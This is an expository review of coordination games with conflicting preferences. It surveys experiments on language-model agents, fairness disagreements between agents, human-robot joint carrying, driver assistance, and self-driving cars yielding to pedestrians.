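A player who always insists on its preferred option against a turn-taker loses (b − d)/2 per round compared with taking turns, where b is the payoff from coordinating on the partner's preferred option and d is the solo payoff. In the 10/7 game, the loss is 3.5 when the solo payoff is 0 but only 0.5 when it is 6. A high solo payoff can therefore make the loss from insisting small even when both players still do better by coordinating than by acting alone.

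Suppose a player copies its partner's previous move. Two copiers take turns forever once exactly one has insisted, as in Lau and Mui's model. A copier also coordinates with a rigid turn-taker by the second round. But it coordinates at most once with a partner that always insists or always yields, because it soon makes the same move as its partner every round. Reciprocity, which serves players well in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, can therefore produce permanent miscoordination here.

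Developers of learning agents were testing coordination between partners with differing preferences before language models became the usual subject. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of multi-agent games, placed agents with unfamiliar partners. In its version of Bach or Stravinsky, some of these partners were stubborn and others took turns. An agent trained only with copies of itself may never have encountered either kind of partner.

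### Language models with assigned personalities

In February 2025, *FAIRGAME* ran the 10/7 game between pairs of agents that used the same language model. The models were Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an OpenAI model identified as GPT-4o in the paper's results and GPT-4 in its list of models. The prompts described each agent as cooperative or selfish and were written in English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese or Mandarin Chinese. Each game lasted ten rounds, and the study repeated every combination ten times.

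All four models matched more often as the rounds went on, but from different starting points and to different degrees.

| Model | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Relatively well matched | Nearly always matched |
| GPT-4o (or GPT-4) | Mostly mismatched | Moderately well matched |
| Mistral Large | Mostly mismatched | Moderately mismatched |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Mostly mismatched | Largely mismatched |

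These descriptions average over languages and personalities. The underlying measure records only whether the two choices agreed, so a pair that took turns and a pair in which one agent always got its favourite would look the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's near-perfect matching is therefore good evidence that the agents coordinated, but it doesn't show whether they did so fairly.

When agents had selfish personalities, matching and earnings both fell sharply. The payoffs had not changed, and an agent interested only in its own points would still prefer 7 to 0. The instruction to be selfish seems to have made agents insist on their own preference, which is self-defeating when the other agent does the same. A company that tells its agent to "put our interests first" might unintentionally get the same result.

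Cooperative agents run the opposite risk, since two agents that always defer also earn nothing. The cooperative pairs did better than the selfish ones, so they can't have deferred to each other in every round. With all four models, agents prompted in French matched more often than those prompted in other languages. A conflict of interest can't explain that difference, because the payoffs were the same in every language.

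Models may also recognise these games. *FAIRGAME* rewrote the prisoner's dilemma as a story about plane-crash survivors deciding whether to hunt together, and replaced the numbers with descriptions of the outcomes. The models still cooperated at similar rates and, when asked, identified the story as a prisoner's dilemma. If they recognise the battle of the sexes just as easily, their choices may partly repeat what textbooks recommend. They might not respond the same way to a real dispute over a database migration.

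### When messages don't help

In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, many of the same researchers then had each agent send its partner one message before every choice. The July 2025 experiment used GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in English, Arabic and Vietnamese. It included about 1,400 games of the 10/7 type, half of them with messages.

Messages mostly did not improve matching over ten rounds. GPT-4o improved only slightly when it could send them, and ended with fewer matches than when it played without them. Llama 4 Maverick improved modestly without messages and got slightly worse with them. The exception was Vietnamese, in which Llama 4 Maverick earned at least as much with messages as without them in every version of the game. The confidence intervals were wide, so these differences are imprecise, but there is no sign of a large benefit.

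This is surprising because messages usually help people in the battle of the sexes, even when both players can send them. Language models could fail to benefit because both insist on their own preferred option, both offer to give way, or they agree on a plan and then don't follow it. The study analyses message length in some depth, but researchers can't distinguish these cases by length. They would have to record which option each message proposed and whether the sender then chose it.

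In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, messages helped Llama 4 Maverick keep cooperating in repeated games, although GPT-4o cooperated slightly less with messages than without. A promise to cooperate leaves less to decide in the prisoner's dilemma than in the 10/7 game, where the agents still have to choose a plan.

### How far newer models differ from GPT-4

GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred option when its partner alternated between the two. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* offers the broadest comparison with later models, covering 25 from seven developers, up to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models made matching choices in 62% to 85% of rounds across six coordination games, two of which were versions of the battle of the sexes. The paper gives no separate rate for those two.

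The rate pooled across the six games is hard to interpret. One game is matching pennies, in which one player wins by matching and the other by avoiding a match, so good players match only half the time. Two others are stag hunts, where a pair counts as perfectly coordinated even if both players always choose the hare, the safer but less rewarding option. Another is a focal-point game without a conflict of interest. A model could therefore have an ordinary pooled rate because it is excellent at finding focal points but very bad at deciding who yields.

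The nine most capable models in the comparison never played each other. In the battle of the sexes, they played with programs that always chose the first option, always chose the second, or alternated. A model that always picked its own favourite would match these three partners in 100%, 0% and 50% of rounds, or half the time overall. Each combination of model, game and partner had one trial, too few to estimate any one model's behaviour reliably. The published dataset includes the games with the alternating program, so researchers could check which models alternate with it.

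The comparison is more informative about willingness to cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas and similar games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models were not consistently more cooperative. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4, a larger OpenAI model, cooperated 48.4% of the time, although it faced only programmed opponents.

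Some of these tendencies could affect turn-taking. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner had cooperated, and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected. If it treated insisting in the 10/7 game as defection, it would behave much like a copier and get stuck when its partner kept insisting. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of cases in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds. With a solo payoff of 8, yielding in the last round loses a point and earns nothing later, so Gemini 3 Pro might well abandon turn-taking at the end. These predictions are guesses based on other games, and a model may not treat yielding over a plan as it treats cooperation in a dilemma.

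The later evidence shows that not all language models fail to coordinate when preferences differ, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so almost perfectly by the end of its games. It is still unclear whether the stubbornness seen in GPT-4 has gone, because the OpenAI model in *FAIRGAME* improved only to a moderate level and the results for the 2026 models are too aggregated to settle the question.

Models' habits of choosing by label or position complicate all these comparisons. Two copies of a model that always pick the first option will match every time, without considering each other, if they see the options in the same order, and will never match if the orders are opposite. When the orders agree, the habit works as an accidental focal point that a human partner wouldn't share. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* randomises the labels and their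 order, which should average out this effect.

### From predicting a partner to acting on the prediction

Real tasks rarely come with a written list of payoffs. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VS-BENCH*, tested fifteen models that read images as well as text. One of their ten games, Battle of the Colors, is a visual version of the battle of the sexes in which players act step by step. The researchers measured how well a model recognised what was on the screen, how often it correctly predicted the other player's next move, and how much it earned. They scaled earnings so that a player who acts at random scores 0 and an ideal player scores 100.

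| Model in Battle of the Colors | Recognition | Prediction | Earnings score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.9% | 60.0% | 33.8 |
| o3 | 85.4% | 61.5% | 16.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.7% | 43.2% | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 38.0% | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 without extended reasoning | 90.8% | 33.8% | 2.5 |

All five models predicted more than the 26.5% of moves that random guessing would, but three of them earned barely more than a random player. As with GPT-4, predicting a partner's moves did not guarantee coordination. Gemini 2.5 and o3 predicted equally well, but Gemini earned twice as much.

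Without extended reasoning, Gemini recognised the scene better but predicted far less accurately and earned almost nothing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also predicted better with reasoning (43.2% against 26.8%), but its earnings score rose only from 1.0 to 2.5. Reasoning before acting therefore seems to help some models coordinate but seems insufficient for others. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the scores reflect both the conflict of interest and the difficulty of moving around a scene, so a low score could come from either.

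### Agents that want to cooperate but disagree about fairness

Two agents that both insist on their own preferred outcome fail to coordinate because neither will give way. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché et al., 2021) examines a less obvious failure, in which both agents want to cooperate but disagree about what is fair.

A hypothetical version of the database case shows how this happens. Suppose the company moves its records many times, and both partners accept a common scale for their payoffs. The weekend is worth 12 to the person and 6 to the agent, and the batches are worth 6 to the person and 8 to the agent. A partner who wants the highest total will choose the weekend every time. One who wants equal turns will alternate. One who wants equal payoffs will choose the weekend in one of every four rounds, which gives each partner an average of 7.5.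 The table assumes every sequence starts with the weekend.

| Rules the partners follow | Match rate | Person's average | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both want the highest total | 100% | 12 | 6 |
| Both want equal turns | 100% | 9 | 7 |
| Both want equal payoffs | 100% | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Highest total and equal turns | 50% | 6 | 3 |
| Highest total and equal payoffs | 25% | 3 | 1.5 |
| Equal turns and equal payoffs | 75% | 6 | 5.5 |

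The two partners hold different rules, and each would earn more by adopting the other's, whichever partner holds which. Neither is greedy, but each partner's choices look to the other like a refusal to cooperate, and an agent designed to punish such refusals would make matters worse. Testing a cooperative agent only with copies of itself would miss the problem, because copies hold the same rule.

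Stastny and colleagues proposed "norm-adaptive" agents, which can follow more than one fairness rule and adapt to their partner. These agents cooperated significantly more in their experiments, but their flexibility can be exploited. If an agent prefers equal payoffs but will accept the highest total when the person holds out for it, a person who would have settled for equal payoffs can get 12 instead of 7.5 by pretending to care only about the total. An agent that refuses to switch can't be exploited this way, but when the two sincerely disagree, they match a quarter of the time. Stastny and colleagues regard this trade-off as fundamental. Two flexible agents can also fail to coordinate if they switch at the same moment, because they swap rules and still disagree.

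### What researchers have checked with people

None of these simulations paired a person with an AI agent. Xu and colleagues recruited 26 people to play their ten games, but only for comparison with the models. The participants averaged 62.7 across all the games, about twice the 31.4 of o3, the best model. This gap shows how much the models could improve, but gives little indication of how a mixed pair would have done.

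Waldner and colleagues' simulated people fit the human evidence badly where it exists. Two aware humans never match in the simulations, whereas real strangers match about half the time on a first attempt and often learn to take turns. The numbers in prospect theory come from experiments with people, but those experiments concern choices between gambles. In Huck and Müller's study, some followers gave up money to punish a leader, which suggests that an insister would not get its favourite outcome from every person, though it did from every simulated learner.

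For language models, Akata and colleagues' experiment with 195 people remains the closest check of whether simulation results hold with human partners. It confirmed that asking GPT-4 to predict its partner's move first helps with people as well as with a program. Wang and colleagues partly tested the effect of selfish and cooperative personalities in a prisoner's dilemma, where people cooperated most with an agent that was neither. The finding about messages has not carried over to people so far. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, talking to GPT-5.2 beforehand made people much more cooperative, but that was also a prisoner's dilemma.

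The evidence that disagreement over fairness hinders coordination is clearer among people. Romero and Zhang's participants had trouble coordinating when the equal outcome differed from the efficient one. The proposed remedy, in which an agent gives up its own fairness rule to reach agreement, is less certain to work with a human partner. It depends on the partner not taking advantage, and Karpus and colleagues found that people exploit a cooperative machine more readily than a cooperative person.

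## Evidence from robots and road traffic

In most of the games described so far, each partner chose without seeing the other's choice, and a wrong guess lost points. Turning a table together takes a person and a robot several seconds, so each can see or feel the other start to move and still change direction. Each partner therefore also signals a preferred direction by starting to move. If neither gives way, the table jams, hits something or falls. Continued disagreement delays the task even when it causes no damage.

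### A robot that estimates its partner's willingness to adapt

*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) considers a person and a robot called HERB who have to carry a table out of a room. The work goes better if the robot faces the door, because its forward sensor then has a clear view of the way out. An inexperienced person may not know this and may prefer the robot to face away from the door.

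In the model, the partners share a single team reward but disagree about how to do the task. The researchers specified in advance that the robot's way was better. This differs from the 10/7 game, where the partners' objectives conflict.

The robot doesn't know how readily a new partner will change direction. The model describes each person by their adaptability α, the probability that they switch to the robot's way after a disagreement. Someone with α = 0 never switches, and someone with α = 1 switches at once. The robot starts by treating five values from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which makes the average 0.5. If the person then sticks to their own direction, Bayes' rule lowers the average to 0.25, and a second refusal lowers it to 0.17. (This leaves out a small allowance in the model for random actions.)

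An invented example shows when the robot should stop insisting. Suppose the robot's way is worth 10 to the team and the person's way is worth 7, and each wasted step cuts the value of finishing by a tenth. Yielding now gives 7. Insisting for one more step, and yielding if that fails, gives

10α + 0.9 × 7 × (1 − α),

which is more than 7 if α is above 0.19. With the estimates above, the robot keeps insisting after one refusal and yields after two. A smaller advantage for its own way, or a higher cost of delay, would make it yield sooner.

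*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) applies the method to an assistive robot arm and describes the two extremes of α, which represents the designers' assumption about the user. If the designers fix α at 0 and make both goals equally costly, the robot always helps with the user's goal. If they fix α at 1, the robot always holds to its own.

### What happened to performance and trust

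The 69 participants in the main experiment worked online rather than carrying a real table, clicking buttons to choose which way to turn it. If their choice matched the robot's, a video showed the table turning. Otherwise, the table stayed where it was. All of them had initially preferred a different arrangement from the robot's.

One group worked with the adaptive robot, another with a robot that always insisted on its own way, and a third with a robot that learned their preference by swapping roles with them. Everyone paired with the insistent robot eventually did the task its way, because they could not finish otherwise. Of those paired with the adaptive robot, 57% switched to its way, compared with 26% of those whose robot had learned their preference.

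Participants rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than the insistent one, although the difference was only just significant (p = 0.048). They rated it no less trustworthy than the robot that learned their preference. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) summarises similar results for table carrying, passing in a hallway and shared control of a robot arm. In all three, teams did better when the robot tried to influence the person than when it only adapted to them, and people trusted the robot about as much.

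The robot's yielding also affected what people did next. In a further experiment with 43 people, the robot discarded its estimate halfway through and began insisting again. Those who had refused to adapt now trusted the robot more, but only 13% of them switched to its way. They had also become more confident that their own way would work.

Another 58 people did the table task and then passed the robot in a simulated hallway, where each partner had to choose a side. Of those who had held out against the robot in the table task, 79% also held out in the hallway, as did half of those who had adapted. One participant explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." Behaviour in the first task explained only about 12% of the variation in the second, so adaptability is not simply a fixed trait. When a robot yields, the current task gets done, but its partner may learn to insist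 in the next one.

An early version of the robot used only the previous step to judge whether the person was adapting. In 23% of cases in a pilot study, the person and the robot kept switching direction at the same moment, like two pedestrians trying to get past each other. When the person returned to their original choice, the robot wrongly classified this as giving way. When it used the previous three steps instead, it could identify such a person as unwilling to adapt.

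*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) reports another online experiment, in which the robot could give instructions such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise." All participants who received these instructions switched to the robot's way of rotating the table, compared with 60% when the robot could only move the table. Trust in the robot was similar in both cases. When the robot instead said it knew the best way to do the task, the benefit was smaller, because participants doubted that it was telling the truth.

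They had no way to check the claim. The same method would steer people just as well towards an arrangement that suited only the robot's owner, because the robot uses whatever ranking of outcomes its designers give it.

### Leaders and followers in recent robots

The table studies are now nearly a decade old. A November 2025 review, *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, reports that designers traditionally assigned roles in advance, giving judgment to the person and repetitive or dangerous work to the machine. Newer systems reassign tasks as conditions change, or shift control between the partners from moment to moment during physical contact.

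A fixed division of control can still suit people. *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025) examined a task requiring control of both position and force. Participants reported less frustration and physical demand when they controlled the position and the robot controlled the force. The study suggests that when the roles are reversed, people have to match their effort to a movement the robot has set. Partners with the same goal may therefore disagree about who should set the pace.

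Some robots leave the choice of route entirely to the person. In *H2-COMPACT* (2025), a Unitree G1 humanoid robot helped carry a box weighing up to 5 kg without knowing where its human partner was going. *H2-COMPACT* measured how hard the person had to push, since leading a responsive robot takes little force. Such a robot has no preference about the route, so it can't come into conflict with the person over it.

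The partners have more to settle when either could choose the route. Yang and Mavrogiannis (2025), in *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport*, had 24 people carry a light stick past an obstacle with a wheeled robot. The pair could pass on the left or the right but could not talk. From both partners' movements, the robot estimated the probability p of each side and calculated the uncertainty

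H = −Σ p log p.

Uncertainty about which side the robot will take, measured as entropy in nats, is 0.69 when the two sides are equally likely and 0.33 when one has a probability of 90%. The robot's planning penalized this uncertainty, so it moved early and took a wider path, which showed the person which side it was taking.

| Robot's method | Successful trials (of 72) | Average time when successful |
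|---|---|---|
| Reduces uncertainty about the side | 98.6% | 28.5 s |
| Same planner without this aim | 88.9% | 28.9 s |
| Follows paths learned from people | 51.4% | 25.0 s |

The other two robots often headed straight for the goal and tried to pass the obstacle on the opposite side from the person, which led to collisions with it. One participant called the robot without the extra aim "a bad teammate that only does what they think is right". But that robot had no preferred side either, so the failures came from uncertainty rather than conflict. A robot that preferred the left could use the same early movement to claim that side, which would make it the leader in the game-theoretic sense.

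Another design lets the robot contribute its own plan while leaving the person able to override it. Yang and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Learning from Humans for Proactive Assistance in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport*, trained a model on recordings of pairs of people carrying a heavy object. The model predicts how the object should move next, and the robot adds a correction based on the force it feels from the person:

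target velocity = predicted velocity + correction for force.

With the published settings, a steady push of 12.5 newtons, measured after the controller filters out small forces, changes the robot's target velocity by 0.5 metres a second. That would cancel a typical forward movement in the trials, so the person can overrule the robot with a known amount of physical effort.

In 108 trials with six users from the researchers' own group, this robot reduced the physical work between the partners by 59% compared with one that moved only when pushed. The average trip fell from 20.1 to 17.5 seconds. These are pilot results for a single workspace and object. Yang and Mavrogiannis assume that the partners have already agreed on an objective, and leave the question of how they might negotiate one to later work.

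### Two drivers with machine assistance

The conflict is clearer in road traffic, because each driver wants the other to give way. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) tested how driver assistance affects such encounters. They had 150 pairs of participants drive small robotic cars over the internet, toward each other on a single-lane road. Leaving the road cut a car's speed by 75%. Each pair played ten rounds, and participants earned up to $1.50 a round for reaching the other end quickly.

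Both partners in these pairs were people, and the assistance had no payoff or objective of its own. The experiment therefore shows how a machine can change the way people treat each other, but not how a person coordinates with an AI system that has its own objective.

Automatic braking stopped a car once when it neared an obstacle, and the driver then had to decide what to do. Automatic steering turned both cars off the road at the last moment if neither driver had swerved. Some pairs had both systems. Half the pairs in the main experiment could send two ready-made messages, "Go ahead" and "Thank you!"

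The table shows the share of rounds that belonged to a sequence of turn-taking, with 15 pairs in each cell.

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both systems | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Without messages, exactly one driver gave way in 34.6% of rounds, and automatic braking raised that share to 48.6%. The braking slowed the cars and gave drivers time to respond to each other, but it did not significantly increase turn-taking by itself. With automatic steering, drivers approached faster, sent fewer messages and usually waited for the car to swerve.

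The payoffs explain much of this. Suppose a driver gets 10 for going straight while the other swerves off the road, and 7 for swerving. Let d be what each driver gets if both go straight.

| | Other driver: straight | Other driver: swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver: straight** | d, d | 10, 7 |
| **Driver: swerve** | 7, 10 | 7, 7 |

With manual driving, the cars crash if both go straight, so d = 0 and the game is Chicken. Automatic steering raises d, which then works like the solo payoff in the database case. When d is above 7, going straight is always best, and when d is above 8.5, taking turns is no longer worthwhile.

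Shirado and colleagues describe the changed game as a prisoner's dilemma, but that is not quite right for a single round, because both drivers swerving is no better for them than both going straight. The possible loss is the extra they could earn by alternating, and the experiment showed little sign of it. Reciprocity disappeared with automatic steering, but it no longer seemed to raise earnings, since drivers in that condition earned more than those in any other, including pairs who successfully took turns.

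Pairs with both systems provide a stronger test. The cars stopped and then slowed before swerving, so going straight together paid less than giving way, and alternating would have paid best. Even with messages, drivers took turns in only 5.3% of rounds. Shirado and colleagues suggest that drivers no longer saw a problem they had to solve together. However, the assistance also reduced the loss from insisting, as a high solo payoff does, and weak incentives could explain part of the result without any change in social norms.

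Current incentives less easily explain what happened when the assisted steering was switched off. Fifteen pairs used it for five rounds and then drove manually for five. Although they were back in ordinary Chicken, the number of rounds in which one driver gave way did not increase significantly. Pairs who made the opposite change adjusted quickly. Five rounds are too few to tell whether turn-taking would have emerged later, but the result suggests that habits formed with assistance can persist after it ends.

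*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism in a Coordination Experiment* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) compared physical model cars with virtual ones in an experiment with 240 people in 120 pairs. Again, no pair with automatic steering took turns in either setting, with or without messaging. One participant with the system "wasn't really concerned about the other driver", while one who drove manually in the physical setting wrote, "We took turns staying on the road." As in 2023, the steering system reduced collisions and raised earnings, so its designers would face a choice between efficiency and courtesy.

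### When the car makes the decision

A self-driving car is a different case because it decides for itself whether to give way. A meeting between such a car and a pedestrian is also a game of Chicken.

Suppose going first is worth g to the pedestrian compared with waiting, and being hit would cost h. If the car stops with probability q, stepping out is worthwhile only if

qg > (1 − q)h, or q > h/(g + h).

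If being hit is 10,000 times as bad as waiting, crossing is worth the risk only when q, the probability that the car stops, is above 99.99%. A human driver who stops 999 times in 1,000 therefore leaves enough doubt to keep the pedestrian waiting, but a car that people know will always stop removes that doubt.

Laboratory results suggest that people may take advantage of such a car. Karpus and colleagues found that people playing Chicken gave way less often to an AI than to another person, though that result was weaker in later experiments. In Nikolaidis and colleagues' hallway study, participants insisted on their own way because they had seen the robot yield before. If a fleet of cars runs the same software, a pedestrian can apply what they learn from one car to the rest. But the car may not recognise the pedestrian from one day to the next, in which case it can't take turns with them.

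An operator could make its cars more assertive by having them move off sooner at junctions or leave smaller gaps. Moving early shows others what the car is trying to do, as it did with the robot carrying the stick. But a car can't credibly commit to going first where someone could be killed, because it has to brake if a person steps out anyway, and people who discover this can ignore the signal. Assertiveness is therefore more useful where the only risk is delay if neither side yields, such as when two cars edge into the same lane at walking pace.

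The pair carrying a table are a team, because neither can move it alone and both want it out of the room. The word doesn't suit the car and the pedestrian, since each would do best on an empty road and they only need to avoid a collision. They can coordinate very well without any joint task, and are closer to Bratman's stranger on Fifth Avenue than to his two friends. Shirado and colleagues' drivers also had separate goals, although some who took turns began to describe themselves as "we".

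### What the road adds and what it hides

Failure was fairly harmless in these physical experiments. The stick weighed 50 grams, the robot moved at no more than 0.3 metres a second, and the model cars fitted in a hand. People may take fewer risks with a real car.

Even a small increase in realism can change how people cooperate. In the 2025 driving experiment, when drivers could send messages and had no automatic steering, 10.7% of rounds with physical cars ended in a crash, compared with 22.7% with virtual cars. Turn-taking rose from 4.7% to 24.7% when drivers of physical cars could send messages, but only from 15.3% to 17.3% for drivers of virtual cars. Participants in both settings saw similar views on a screen, and Shirado and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to knowing that the cars were real. A driving simulator could therefore misrepresent how often people cooperate on a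 road.

Encounters on public roads have real consequences, but researchers don't set the payoffs. A camera can record who went first, how long each side waited and how close they came to each other, but not why a self-driving car stopped. The car may have been yielding by design, obeying a traffic rule or failing to identify what was ahead. A driver who cuts in front of it may be exploiting its caution, or may cut in front of everyone.

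Researchers could separate some of these explanations when a software update makes an operator's cars more assertive. They would compare how often other road users go ahead of the cars before the update and after it, at the same junctions and with similar gaps in traffic. They would also track human-driven cars on the same roads to check whether other conditions had changed. The comparison could measure how people respond to the cars' disposition, but researchers would still have to get the cars' objective from the operator's records or infer it.
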